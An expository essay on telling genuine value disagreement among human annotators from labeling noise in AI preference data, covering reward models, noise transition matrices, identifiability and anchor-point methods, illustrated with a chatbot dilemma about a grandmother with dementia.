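# Telling value disagreement from labeling noise

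## Human labels, noise models and the question of identifiability

Developers of AI systems pay people called annotators to label items, for example by judging whether a comment is abusive or which of two chatbot answers is better. Annotators often give the same item different labels. Sometimes the cause is labeling noise, meaning that an annotator gave a label they would not have given if attentive, informed and correctly instructed. In other cases, the annotators hold different values and each would stand by their label. A file of labels records both cases in the same way.

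In a hypothetical comparison, a woman writes to a chatbot about her grandmother, who has dementia and asks every evening when her husband will be home. He died four years ago. Answer A suggests saying that he is out for now and changing the subject. Answer B suggests telling her gently, each time, that he has died. In a large pool of annotators, 70% choose A and 30% choose B.

What a developer should do with this split depends on why the 30% picked B. If they misread the prompt or hit the wrong key, their labels are errors and the developer should remove them. If they think it wrong to deceive someone about her husband's death, however kindly, removing their labels removes a moral view from the data, and the chatbot will advise its users as if nobody held it. Some of the 30% may also have had no view and picked B only because they had to choose, in which case the form needs changing. *What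 Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) assigns a different action to each case: denoise the labels, personalize the model, or ask further questions.

The choice of whose labels to discount can change a dataset substantially. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dropped the least consistent annotators from human-feedback data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. One way to decide which labels to discount is by the kind of task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when annotators must draw on their own beliefs. The dementia item calls on beliefs, but people misclick on such items too, so the kind of task does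 not determine whether any single label is signal or noise.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up learning from comparisons to deep neural networks. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a function that gives every clip a number, its reward, so that the clips people preferred tend to score higher. They trained the agent to maximize that reward. For a chatbot, a prompt with an answer takes the place of the clip, and developers often build the reward model from a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

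The link between rewards and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of zero gives an even split, and a gap of 3 gives about 95% for the better answer. The 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Fitting a reward model means adjusting the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If each item has only one label, the 70% figure doesn't appear in the data, and the reward model can estimate it only by pooling over similar items.

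Reinforcement learning then shifts the chatbot toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting model. This step can turn a modest majority into near unanimity. Under Liu and colleagues' solution for the best trade-off between score and penalty, training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by (7/3)^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If β = 0.1 and the chatbot began by giving the two answers equally often, it ends up giving A about 4,800 times for every B.

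Direct preference optimization achieves the same goal without a separate reward model. An answer's reward is defined as β times the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the developer fit the chatbot directly to the comparisons.

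Human comparisons are now one of several reward signals. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on human preferences, collected from annotators at several vendors. Microsoft combines this model's scores with verdicts from AI judges and with automatic checks, such as whether a response stays within a word limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) likewise lists human and synthetic reward signals.

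### One reward for everyone

The formulas above contain one function r and no index for the annotator. Liu and colleagues point out that this assumes all annotators share a single preference mechanism. Under this model, the 70/30 split can only mean that everyone has the same mild preference for A and 30% of choices happen to go against it.

Some refinements keep the shared reward and add a reliability score for each annotator, which is higher the more closely that person's choices follow the common ranking. Someone who consistently puts honesty first therefore gets a low score when the common ranking does not. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explicitly treat the Bradley-Terry model as representing true human intention and attribute departures from it to outside causes such as distraction or tampering.

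Few users of the model would defend it as a theory of values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls it deliberately minimal and recommends it for the simple loss it yields. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists recent work that challenges the single reward, including the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries gave preferences that turned out to be subjective and dependent on context. But a developer who fits one shared reward cannot represent the separate preferences of a stable minority, whatever the developer believes about values.

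### True labels and transition matrices

Much of the theory of mislabeled data comes from a neighboring field, learning with noisy labels, where the standard item is a photograph. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, set the problem up as follows. An item x has a true label, a single correct answer that the developer does not see, and an observed or noisy label, which may differ from it. The transition matrix T(x) gives the probability of each observed label for each true label. For two classes it might look like this:

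| | Observed label A | Observed label B |
|---|---|---|
| True label A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| True label B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row of the matrix sums to 1. If the true label of the dementia item is A, this matrix yields the 70/30 split, and every vote for B is an error. That conclusion follows from assuming that there is one true label and that it is A, not from the votes.

The simplest form of T(x) is uniform noise, where errors are equally likely on every item and spread evenly across the wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues assumed something similar in their reward model, a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make errors when one option is far better. Half of the random answers favor the better option, so predicted agreement cannot exceed 95%. On the dementia item, this allowance would raise the estimated reward gap from 0.85 to about 0.96, because it treats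 slightly more of the dissent as error by assumption.

With class-dependent noise, the error rates depend only on an item's true label. For example, people are more likely to mislabel a dog as a cat than as a boat (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020, *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*). Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, found such patterns in real annotators. They paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with three workers labeling each image. The workers swapped trucks and automobiles roughly 25% to 30% of the time, far more often than they confused most other pairs. In a preference comparison, the only classes are "A is better" and "B is better", so class-dependent noise would be something like a habit of picking whichever answer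 comes first.

Instance-dependent noise varies from item to item, even among items with the same true label. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) reduced the contrast in a photograph of a dog until the fur, snout and ears faded and the outline could pass for a black cat. Annotators are more likely to mislabel that image than a well-lit photograph of a dog. This noise model is the most realistic, but it is also the hardest to work with because, as Berthon and colleagues note, each constant in the matrix becomes a function of the whole image.

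Wei and colleagues tested whether human label noise depends only on an image's class. They sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures, estimated the error rates in each cluster, and compared them with artificial noise that had the same average rates but depended only on the class. The error rates differed far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). They also found labels that count as noise only because the dataset allows one answer per picture. In CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred classes, some photographs officially labeled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and annotators tend to label them "man".

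Xu and colleagues extend instance-dependent noise to preference comparisons. Let p be the probability that true intention favors an answer and ε the probability that the label is then flipped. The observed label favors that answer with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Earlier methods used one ε for the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues let it vary with the length of the answers, how improbable the text is under a language model, and the gap between the two answers' scores.

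### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that enough data would reveal it. For a noise model, let θ be the unknowns for an item x, namely T(x) and the probabilities of the true labels, and let P_θ be the distribution of observable data that θ implies. Then θ is identifiable if P_θ ≠ P_θ′ whenever θ ≠ θ′.

An example from Liu, Cheng and Zhang shows how this can fail. Many items look alike in the recorded data, each has one vote, and 70% of the votes are for A. One explanation is that A is the right answer for every item and annotators get it wrong 30% of the time. Another is that A is right for 70% of the items, annotators mistake a true A for B 10% of the time, and they mistake a true B for A 23.3% of the time. The share of A votes is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233, which is again 0.7. But every B vote is an error under the first explanation,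 while fewer than a quarter are under the second. The flipping model for comparisons has the same problem, since a p of 0.9 with an ε of 0.25 predicts 70%, and so does a p of 0.7 with no flipping.

This problem is different from having too little data. *A general theory of identification* (2020) recounts that the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term in 1949, insisted on separating the variability of finite samples from the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations. With 100 votes, chance leaves the 70% uncertain by about nine points either way, and with 10,000 votes by about one point. The extra votes make the estimate of the vote share more precise, but they don't help us choose between accounts that imply exactly the same share. Saravanan and colleagues state that if two accounts imply the same data, any test to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the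 time under one of them.

Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Adding 5 to every reward leaves all Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards, but no ranking of answers depends on that level. Failing to identify the cause of a 70/30 split matters more, because the right response depends on the cause. Identifying it requires a different kind of observation or an assumption from outside the data.

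### Three ways to get 70/30

The idea of a single true label fits the dementia item poorly, and Saravanan and colleagues don't assume one. They describe three possible sources of the split among annotators: people may differ in stable ways, the same person may answer differently on different occasions, and some people may have no preference between the answers.

Suppose first that 70% of annotators would choose A every time and 30% would choose B every time. All the disagreement is then persistent, because it comes from stable differences between annotators. Now suppose instead that all annotators lean toward A equally, and each picks it with probability 0.7 on any given day. The disagreement is then entirely momentary, and a different 30% would make up the minority tomorrow. Or suppose that 40% of annotators prefer A and the other 60% have no preference. If the question is a forced choice,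 meaning it allows only two answers, those 60% choose at random and split evenly. A again gets 70% and B gets 30%, even though no annotator prefers B.

Real pools presumably mix all of these. Survey researchers have long known that some people answer without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which the same respondents' answers to some political questions at different times barely correlated. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out in the question, so a change of wording can change their answer. Ghafouri and colleagues expect both behaviors to be most common on unfamiliar and value-laden questions, and less of a problem where one answer is clearly better. In the 2017 experiments, contractors without a preference could call two clips equally good, which Christiano and colleagues recorded as half a vote for each, or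 say that they could not compare them, which kept the comparison out of the data.

Persistent disagreement is not necessarily disagreement about values. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. The two will then disagree on item after item because they define the word differently. An annotator who misunderstood the instructions from the start can disagree with the others just as consistently.

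## Deciding what would count as an error

An annotator who keeps misreading an item can give the same labels as one with a lasting conviction, so a developer who wants to count errors has to define an error first. Suppose 100 annotators judge the dementia item, and we knew why each of the 30 who chose B did so. Four meant to press A. Six believe the grandmother will remember the news after a few evenings, and would choose A if they knew that she will hear it as new each time. Five answered in anger over a lie in their own family and would choose A the next morning. The other 15 know the facts, have thought it over, and believe it is wrong to deceive her.

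| Standard of error | Errors among the 30 labels |
|---|---|
| A slip: the annotator meant to give the other label | 4 |
| A slip or a false factual belief | 10 |
| A label the annotator would withdraw once informed and calm | 15 |
| A label contrary to the instruction "choose the answer you think better" | 4 |
| A label contrary to the instruction "choose the answer that upsets the patient less" | 30 |

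All five rows describe the same 100 labels. Any statistic a developer computes from those labels has the same value in every row, so the developer cannot use it to choose between the rows.

Slips are the least disputed errors, because the annotator would immediately agree that the label was wrong. A label based on a false belief is almost as clearly an error when the facts are settled. The facts may not be settled here, because a defender of B could reply that people with dementia notice when their family is being evasive.

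Instructions are the easiest standard to apply, since the developer has them in writing. But whoever writes "choose the answer that upsets the patient less" has settled the moral question before any annotator sees the item, and the 15 then count as careless workers. Strict instructions can also produce agreement about the wrong thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* retells the story of UCLA researchers who wanted high agreement and built a coding scheme for television violence. The scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, though few viewers would have grouped them together.

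The standard of withdrawal on reflection has a precedent in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls wanted moral theory to start from "considered judgments", those people make when nothing is likely to distort their moral sense. He set aside judgments that people make with little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This test would exclude the five angry votes. Rawls also left the remaining judgments open to revision. A person revises particular judgments and general principles against each other until they fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

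### How annotation teams sort their problems

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had labeled data, nine of whom had also managed annotation. From these they identified five sources of trouble.

| Source | Definition | Suggested remedy | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Retrain, give feedback or filter annotators | 8 |
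| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | Improve the instructions or the categories | 7 |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | Reprocess or filter the data | 2 |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the categories | 9 |
| Identity | The annotator is outside the intended population, such as an AI model answering for humans | Filter annotators | 2 |

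Much of the research on annotation error concerns workers who game the task for pay. The interviewees more often described good-faith mistakes, which came from fatigue or shortcuts such as judging a text's mood by its keywords.

The 15 votes for the honest answer reflect subjectivity if the instructions leave the choice open, and are errors if the instructions require the comforting answer. Better categories might help with subjectivity, for instance if raters judged separately which answer is kinder and which is more honest. Tighter instructions would remove the disagreement, but only by telling the 15 raters to answer from someone else's values.

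In practice, people often make cruder distinctions than those in the table. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and co-authors that managers tend to treat all low-agreement labels as errors, reject the work and refuse to pay for it. Three of the interviewees believed their own items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single label for the next stage.

Researchers define "error" differently. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure every label by its distance from a reference label. They call the part caused by task ambiguity "systematic error", although they consider it largely unavoidable. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) reserve "error" for labels that people give for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction or a misclick. A label that departs from the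 reference because the annotator read the text in a different but defensible way is therefore an error under the first definition but not the second.

### Unwanted by whom?

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as variability in judgments that should be identical, so even a judgment that its author would always defend can be noise. Their main example is criminal sentencing. Kahneman explains in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that judges should be interchangeable, so it is noise when two of them give different sentences in identical cases.

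*Precision in the Face of Noise*, a summary for cancer doctors, divides system noise into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is the steady difference between a harsh judge and a lenient one. Pattern noise arises when judges respond differently to particular cases, and it includes occasion noise, which comes from passing causes such as tiredness. The parts combine as squares: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². If level noise is 3 months of prison and pattern noise is 4, system noise is 5. If a judge became perfectly steady from day to day, only the occasion noise would disappear. Under this definition, most persistent disagreement between annotators would still be noise.

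The definition depends on the word "unwanted", though. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman told Nesterak that the book is mainly about organizations that want to speak with one voice, and that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. Judges have resisted the demand for uniformity. When American sentencing guidelines became advisory in 2005, after two decades in force, variability returned to roughly its old level and the judges were happier. In Kahneman's account, judges see their own sense of justice as the proper measuring instrument.

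The book's formula for accuracy, in which mean squared error equals bias² plus noise², also needs a true value to measure errors from. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* separates predictive judgments, which estimate such a value, from evaluative ones, which may have nothing to check against. A developer can reasonably want one answer to a commonsense question. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (2024) found enough noise in the labels of two commonsense tests to shift the estimated performance of both people and ChatGPT. The dementia item has no agreed true value, so the only reason to call dissent on it noise is a wish for uniformity. A court has a strong reason to want uniformity, because unequal sentences for equal crimes are unfair, but a chatbot developer has a weaker one, because a chatbot can describe both views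 to the granddaughter.

Xu, Santosh and Plank take nearly the opposite position. They call legitimate disagreement "human label variation" and argue that datasets should preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it embodies the plurality of human values. They think using this variation to make models more accurate is better than discarding it but still undervalues it. In one of their examples, about whether a language model would need a body to be sentient, one annotator preferred a flat "no" and another preferred an answer that left the matter open. For institutions that must reach a single decision, they point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and also record the dissents.

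Their position keeps the 15 honest votes from being counted as errors, but it doesn't show which votes are honest. Misclicks also create variation, and the authors exclude them for having "invalid reasons", but the labels don't show an annotator's reasons. The authors concede that reliably separating error from variation is an unsolved practical problem.

A compromise is to define error according to the task. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* borrows a scale with three kinds of content. For manifest content, such as the number of times a name occurs in a document, disagreement is noise. For latent patterns, such as the object in a blurred photograph, some reasonable disagreement remains even with good guidelines. For latent projective content, such as sexist language, a developer should expect answers to vary. The scale can help a developer decide how much disagreement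 to tolerate overall, but not which labels to remove.

All these positions depend on the assumption that each label expresses some judgment, right or wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels express none. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard chatbot greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to say what value these ratings express, or which rating would be correct. Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the objection that a richer noise model would account for such cases. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. But treating all instability as random scatter around a preference also means attributing preferences to people who have none. They also argue against blaming inattention, because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention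 checks.

### Three tests of a principled minority judgment

A developer who chooses to measure error against annotators' own considered judgment can check whether an annotator gives the same label when asked again, whether the label fits their other judgments, and whether they keep it after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Ghafouri and colleagues list similar signs of a genuine preference from survey research, and add that the preference should stay the same when the question is reworded and should predict what people do.

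Asking annotators the same question again catches most slips, since few people hit the wrong key twice on the same item, and it exposes many answers from people with no preference. But it misses every mistake that lasts. The six annotators who expect the grandmother to remember would choose B each time until someone corrected them. It also wrongly flags people who feel the pull of both honesty and comfort, and who may answer differently in March and April with good reasons both times. Repeat studies would be needed to measure how stable real answers are.

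Coherence is a more demanding test, but an annotator who consistently misreads the instructions can also pass it. An annotator from a fact-checking project might take "choose the better answer" to mean "choose the more accurate answer". He would pick B for the grandmother because A contains a falsehood, and again a month later. Over hundreds of items, he would reject every answer that recommends a white lie. A colleague who thinks all lying is wrong would leave the same record. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency checks cannot detect such a misreading. They recommend interviewing annotators about how they read the criteria, or testing statistically whether an item works differently for different groups.

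Another weakness of the coherence test is that an analyst has to decide which items are alike. Someone who would tell the grandmother the truth but praise a child's bad drawing looks inconsistent if the analyst groups both items under "honesty", but consistent if the analyst asks what each person is entitled to know.

Information and reflection do separate the fact-checker from his colleague. Once he learns that "better" meant "better advice", he moves to A, while she stays with B. Separating them this way requires going back to the annotators, as some projects do when they have people review their own labels. But reflection can create a judgment as well as reveal one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, recount an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people's choices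 violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some reversed their verdicts after the experimenters argued for one answer. An argument for the other answer might have moved people too. Similarly, a minority annotator who hears that 70% of the pool disagrees may give in for reasons unrelated to the grandmother.

### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

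The fact-checker and his colleague illustrate a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved about inferring what people want from what they do. Their proof represents a person by three mathematical objects. The policy π is the complete list of what the person would do in every situation. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The observer tries to recover p and R from perfect knowledge of π, which is more than any set of labels could provide.

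Any reward function fits. Take whichever R you like and pair it with a planner that outputs π regardless of its input. The observer can also reverse any explanation that fits. Define the opposite planner −p as the one that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

A person with the opposite values and the opposite planning behaves identically in every situation.

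Suppose an annotator judges three items, each offering a truthful answer and a comforting untruth. In the first, the grandmother asks for her husband. In the second, a friend asks whether his dull novel is good. In the third, a dying man asks whether his son forgave him, and the son did not. The annotator picks the truthful answer for the first two items and the comforting untruth for the third.

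| Explanation | Values | How the annotator chooses | Mistaken labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with one lapse | Truth +1, comfort −1 | Takes the higher value, but the lower one on item 3, when tired | Item 3 |
| Opposite values and planning | Truth −1, comfort +1 | Takes the lower value, but the higher one on item 3, when tired | Items 1 and 2 |
| Perfectly rational | +1 for each label given, 0 for the others | Always takes the higher value | None |
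| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Gives these three labels whatever the values | None |

All four explanations predict the same three labels but differ in which ones count as mistakes. The perfectly rational reading isn't absurd, since many honest people would make an exception at a deathbed.

Preferring the simplest explanation cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R). Applying p to R in any pair that fits produces π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The perfectly rational and indifferent explanations are almost that simple, because a program can build them from π with a few extra instructions. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, so it barely changes the program's length.

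A realistic account of a person has to be long because it must specify how strong each bias is and where it operates. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favors the degenerate explanations over the realistic one.

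Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results on degenerate and reversed explanations, provided that the programming language can express the basic operations briefly. Without this condition, someone could contrive a language in which the correct explanation is a single character. Their claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter which one we use. The difference between the first two annotators in the table does matter, because a chatbot that serves the first should tell her the truth, while one that serves the second should comfort her.

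### Replies to the result

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the winning hand. We would normally find out which by watching her in other games, but they note that we already rely on many normative assumptions to interpret those games.

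The Bradley-Terry model contains one such assumption, that people choose the better answer more often than not and otherwise err at random. This assumption rules out the reversed annotator, but it fails when errors are systematic. Under it, we would count the fact-checker's misreading as part of his values.

Another reply is to restrict the planner to known biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work that assumed particular flaws, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) reports that a correct model of someone's irrationality can make inference more accurate than it would be for a rational agent. But knowing the form of a bias is not always enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies agents whose patience depends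 on how far off a reward is, like a person who would wait an extra day for more money next month but not today. Even an observer with a model of this tendency cannot learn enough about the agents' rewards from their behavior to identify the best policy for them.

For labeled data, the reversed annotator is a minor worry, since no developer believes that people aim for the worse answer. It is harder to choose between closer explanations, such as whether the label on item 3 was a lapse or a deathbed exception, or whether the fact-checker's record reflects a misreading or a principle. Modest assumptions can separate these, such as that a tired annotator will not repeat the lapse when fresh, and that a person who keeps a label after learning what the instructions meant really means it. The second assumption is also normative, because what people say after reflection is still only more behavior,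 and a developer has to decide to give it more authority than the original click.

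## What one label per item can show

Most datasets in machine learning have a single label for each item, as Zhu, Wang and Liu note in *Beyond Images* (2022). A developer can train a model on such a dataset to predict the label of any item. With enough data, the probability the model assigns to a label approaches that label's vote share, the fraction of a large pool of annotators who would choose it for that item. But even a developer who knew every vote share exactly could not tell how many of the dissenting votes are errors.

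With two possible labels, A and B, the noise model ties the vote share to three unknowns:

v = p·h + (1 − p)·f

Here v is the share of A labels, and p is the probability that an item's true label is A. The hit rate h is the chance that an item whose true label is A is labeled A, and the false-alarm rate f is the chance that an item whose true label is B is labeled A. The probability p can lie between 0 and 1 because items that look alike in the recorded data may have different true labels.

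The two explanations in the 70% example from Liu and colleagues are p = 1 with h = 0.7, and p = 0.7 with h = 0.9 and f = 0.233. Both give v = 0.7, so the vote share does not determine the unknowns, and T(x) is not identifiable.

The usual restrictions on noise barely narrow the range. Many methods require the two error rates to sum to less than 1, which means only that h is greater than f. The values p = 0, h = 0.8 and f = 0.7 satisfy this condition and again give 70%, but every vote for A is an error. Under the stricter condition that annotators are right more than half the time about each true label, p can still be anything above 0.4. Errors can then make up any fraction of the votes for B, from none (p = 0.7, h = 1, f = 0) to all of them (p = 1, h = 0.7).

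*Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general argument. If noise enters in two steps, the transition matrix is a product of two matrices. A developer can count both steps as noise, or treat the result of the first step as the true label and count only the second as noise. The observed labels are the same either way. On the dementia item, the first step could be a false belief about the grandmother's memory and the second a misclick, and a developer cannot tell from the labels whether to count the belief as noise.

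### Anchor points

An anchor point is an item whose true label is certain. If annotators are marking online comments as abusive or acceptable, a death threat could be an anchor for "abusive" and a polite thank-you an anchor for "acceptable". For an anchor x of class i, the probability of observing label j is

P(observed j | x) = Σₖ Tₖⱼ(x) · P(true k | x) = Tᵢⱼ(x),

because the true label is i with probability 1 and every other term is zero. With two labels, setting p = 1 in the formula for the vote share gives v = h, and setting p = 0 gives v = f. The vote shares of the anchors are the two rates we were missing.

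If noise is class-dependent, the same h and f hold for every item, so one anchor of each class is enough. Suppose a rather careless pool marks the abusive anchors as abusive 90% of the time and the acceptable ones 20% of the time. Another comment has a vote share of 55%. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (v − f) / (h − f) = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.5.

Among 100 such comments with one label each, about 50 are abusive and the rest are acceptable. Five of the abusive comments and 10 of the acceptable ones have the wrong label, so 15 of the 100 labels are errors.

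This calculation fails if noise varies from item to item. The comments at 55% might all be abusive but sarcastic, so that 45% of annotators miss the insult. Then p = 1 and h(x) = 0.55, and 45 of the 100 labels are errors instead of 15. The anchors cannot rule this out, because they show the error rates only for the anchor items.

Preference data have anchors too, such as a comparison between a sensible answer and gibberish, but people's values don't differ on those comparisons. A contested item cannot be an anchor, because people dispute its true label. The developer therefore has to use error rates from other items, so the result depends on what else is in the file. The table shows the results of applying the anchor method to the dementia item, where 70% choose A, in two hypothetical files.

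| Other items in the file | h and f taken from the extremes | Estimated probability that A is the true label | Votes for B counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many easy comparisons, with vote shares from 3% to 97% | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.71 | 7% |
| Only moral dilemmas, with vote shares from 25% to 80% | 0.80 and 0.25 | 0.82 | 55% |

In the file of dilemmas, the method treats the item with an 80% majority as certain. It therefore counts the whole 20% minority as errors and applies the same error rate to the dilemma about the grandmother.

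The estimate from the file with easy comparisons seems to protect the minority because it treats A as right for 71% of items like this one and B as right for the rest. If this item has one true label and the error rate is 3% on every item, a hundred annotators would split about 97 to 3. A split of 70 to 30 would show that at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but a developer with one label per item can't see how annotators split.

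There is also little reason to expect error rates on gibberish to match those on the dementia item. Annotators may misread a long, painful prompt more often, or read it more carefully.

### When no item is certain

Usually nobody marks the anchors in advance, so developers train a model on the observed labels and, for each class, pick the item with the highest predicted probability of that label. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, object that the estimate then depends on the model's accuracy at one item per class. In the worst case, the error of such a prediction shrinks only in proportion to n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of labeled items, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With ten features and α = 1, the exponent is −1/12,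 so halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an ordinary average.

Better prediction does not help if the data contain no anchors. Suppose comments come in two recognizable kinds, and annotators mark 83% of the first kind and 27% of the second as abusive. Perhaps all comments of the first kind are abusive and all of the second are acceptable, with h = 0.83 and f = 0.27. Or perhaps 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second are abusive, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.2. Both accounts fit the data exactly. The anchor method always gives the first, because it treats the most extreme vote shares as the rates for items that are certainly abusive or certainly acceptable. Of all the accounts that fit, this one has the highest error rates.

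Irreducibility is the assumption that justifies this choice. Liu and colleagues explain it through an older problem, estimating the proportions of a mixture. Let F be the distribution of comments labeled acceptable, H the distribution of comments labeled abusive, and J the distribution of comments that really are acceptable. Under class-dependent noise,

F = (1 − κ)·J + κ·H

for some proportion κ. The developer observes F and H but neither J nor κ. The proportion is identifiable if J is irreducible with respect to H, meaning that J is not itself a mixture containing some positive share of H. In other words, no part of the truly acceptable comments looks just like the pile labeled abusive. Anchors guarantee this, because the pile labeled abusive then includes some comments of a kind that is never acceptable.

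Liu and colleagues prove that, with two classes, finding the mixture proportions for both piles is equivalent to finding the two error rates. They found no easy extension to more classes. The assumption is hard to defend on moral questions because it requires one kind of item for which B could never be the better answer and another for which A could never be. Easy comparisons may meet this requirement, but then the developer is again applying error rates from easy comparisons to the other items.

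With three or more classes, Li and colleagues can estimate a class-dependent matrix without anchors. For three classes, each item's true-label probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Noise maps this triangle onto a smaller one that contains all the observed label probabilities. Many triangles would enclose the observed points, and Li and colleagues choose the one with the smallest area. They prove that this recovers the true matrix if the items are "sufficiently scattered", which requires their points in the original triangle to roughly surround the circle that just touches its three sides. No item has to be at a corner, but each side needs some items, for which one of the three labels has zero probability.

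With two classes, the triangle becomes a line segment, and the condition requires items at both ends. Those items are anchors, so the method offers nothing new for a comparison of two answers.

De Juan and colleagues replace the single extreme item with a group. For each class, they train a selector to accept at least a set fraction of the items while keeping the share of other labels among them as low as possible. They then use the label frequencies in the accepted group to estimate the transition probabilities for that class. They also prove what they believe is the first error bound for estimating the transition matrix from a finite sample. The bound has terms for sampling error and impurity, the share of accepted items whose true label is not that class.

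With the comment example's rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the bound multiplies impurity by 2/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 2.9. With 10,000 accepted items, sampling adds an error of at most about 0.03 at 95% confidence. If the purest available group is 5% impure, the bound allows a further error of 0.14, which more data will not remove. In a file of contested questions, the purest group might be 30% impure, and the bound would then allow an error of more than 0.8 in a probability.

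On datasets of letters and handwritten digits, the new method's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the usual anchor method's error leveled off. De Juan and colleagues still assume that noise depends only on the class. They say this has worked in practice even where noise may vary between items, but their bound doesn't cover that case.

### Borrowing labels from neighbors

Clusterability removes the need for an item whose true label is certain. In *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) assume instead that each item and its two nearest neighbors have the same true label, which need not be known. They measure nearness between representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each item. If the three items also have the same error rates, and their annotators err independently, then one label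 for each of the three items gives the same information as three labels for one item, which is the number needed to identify T(x).

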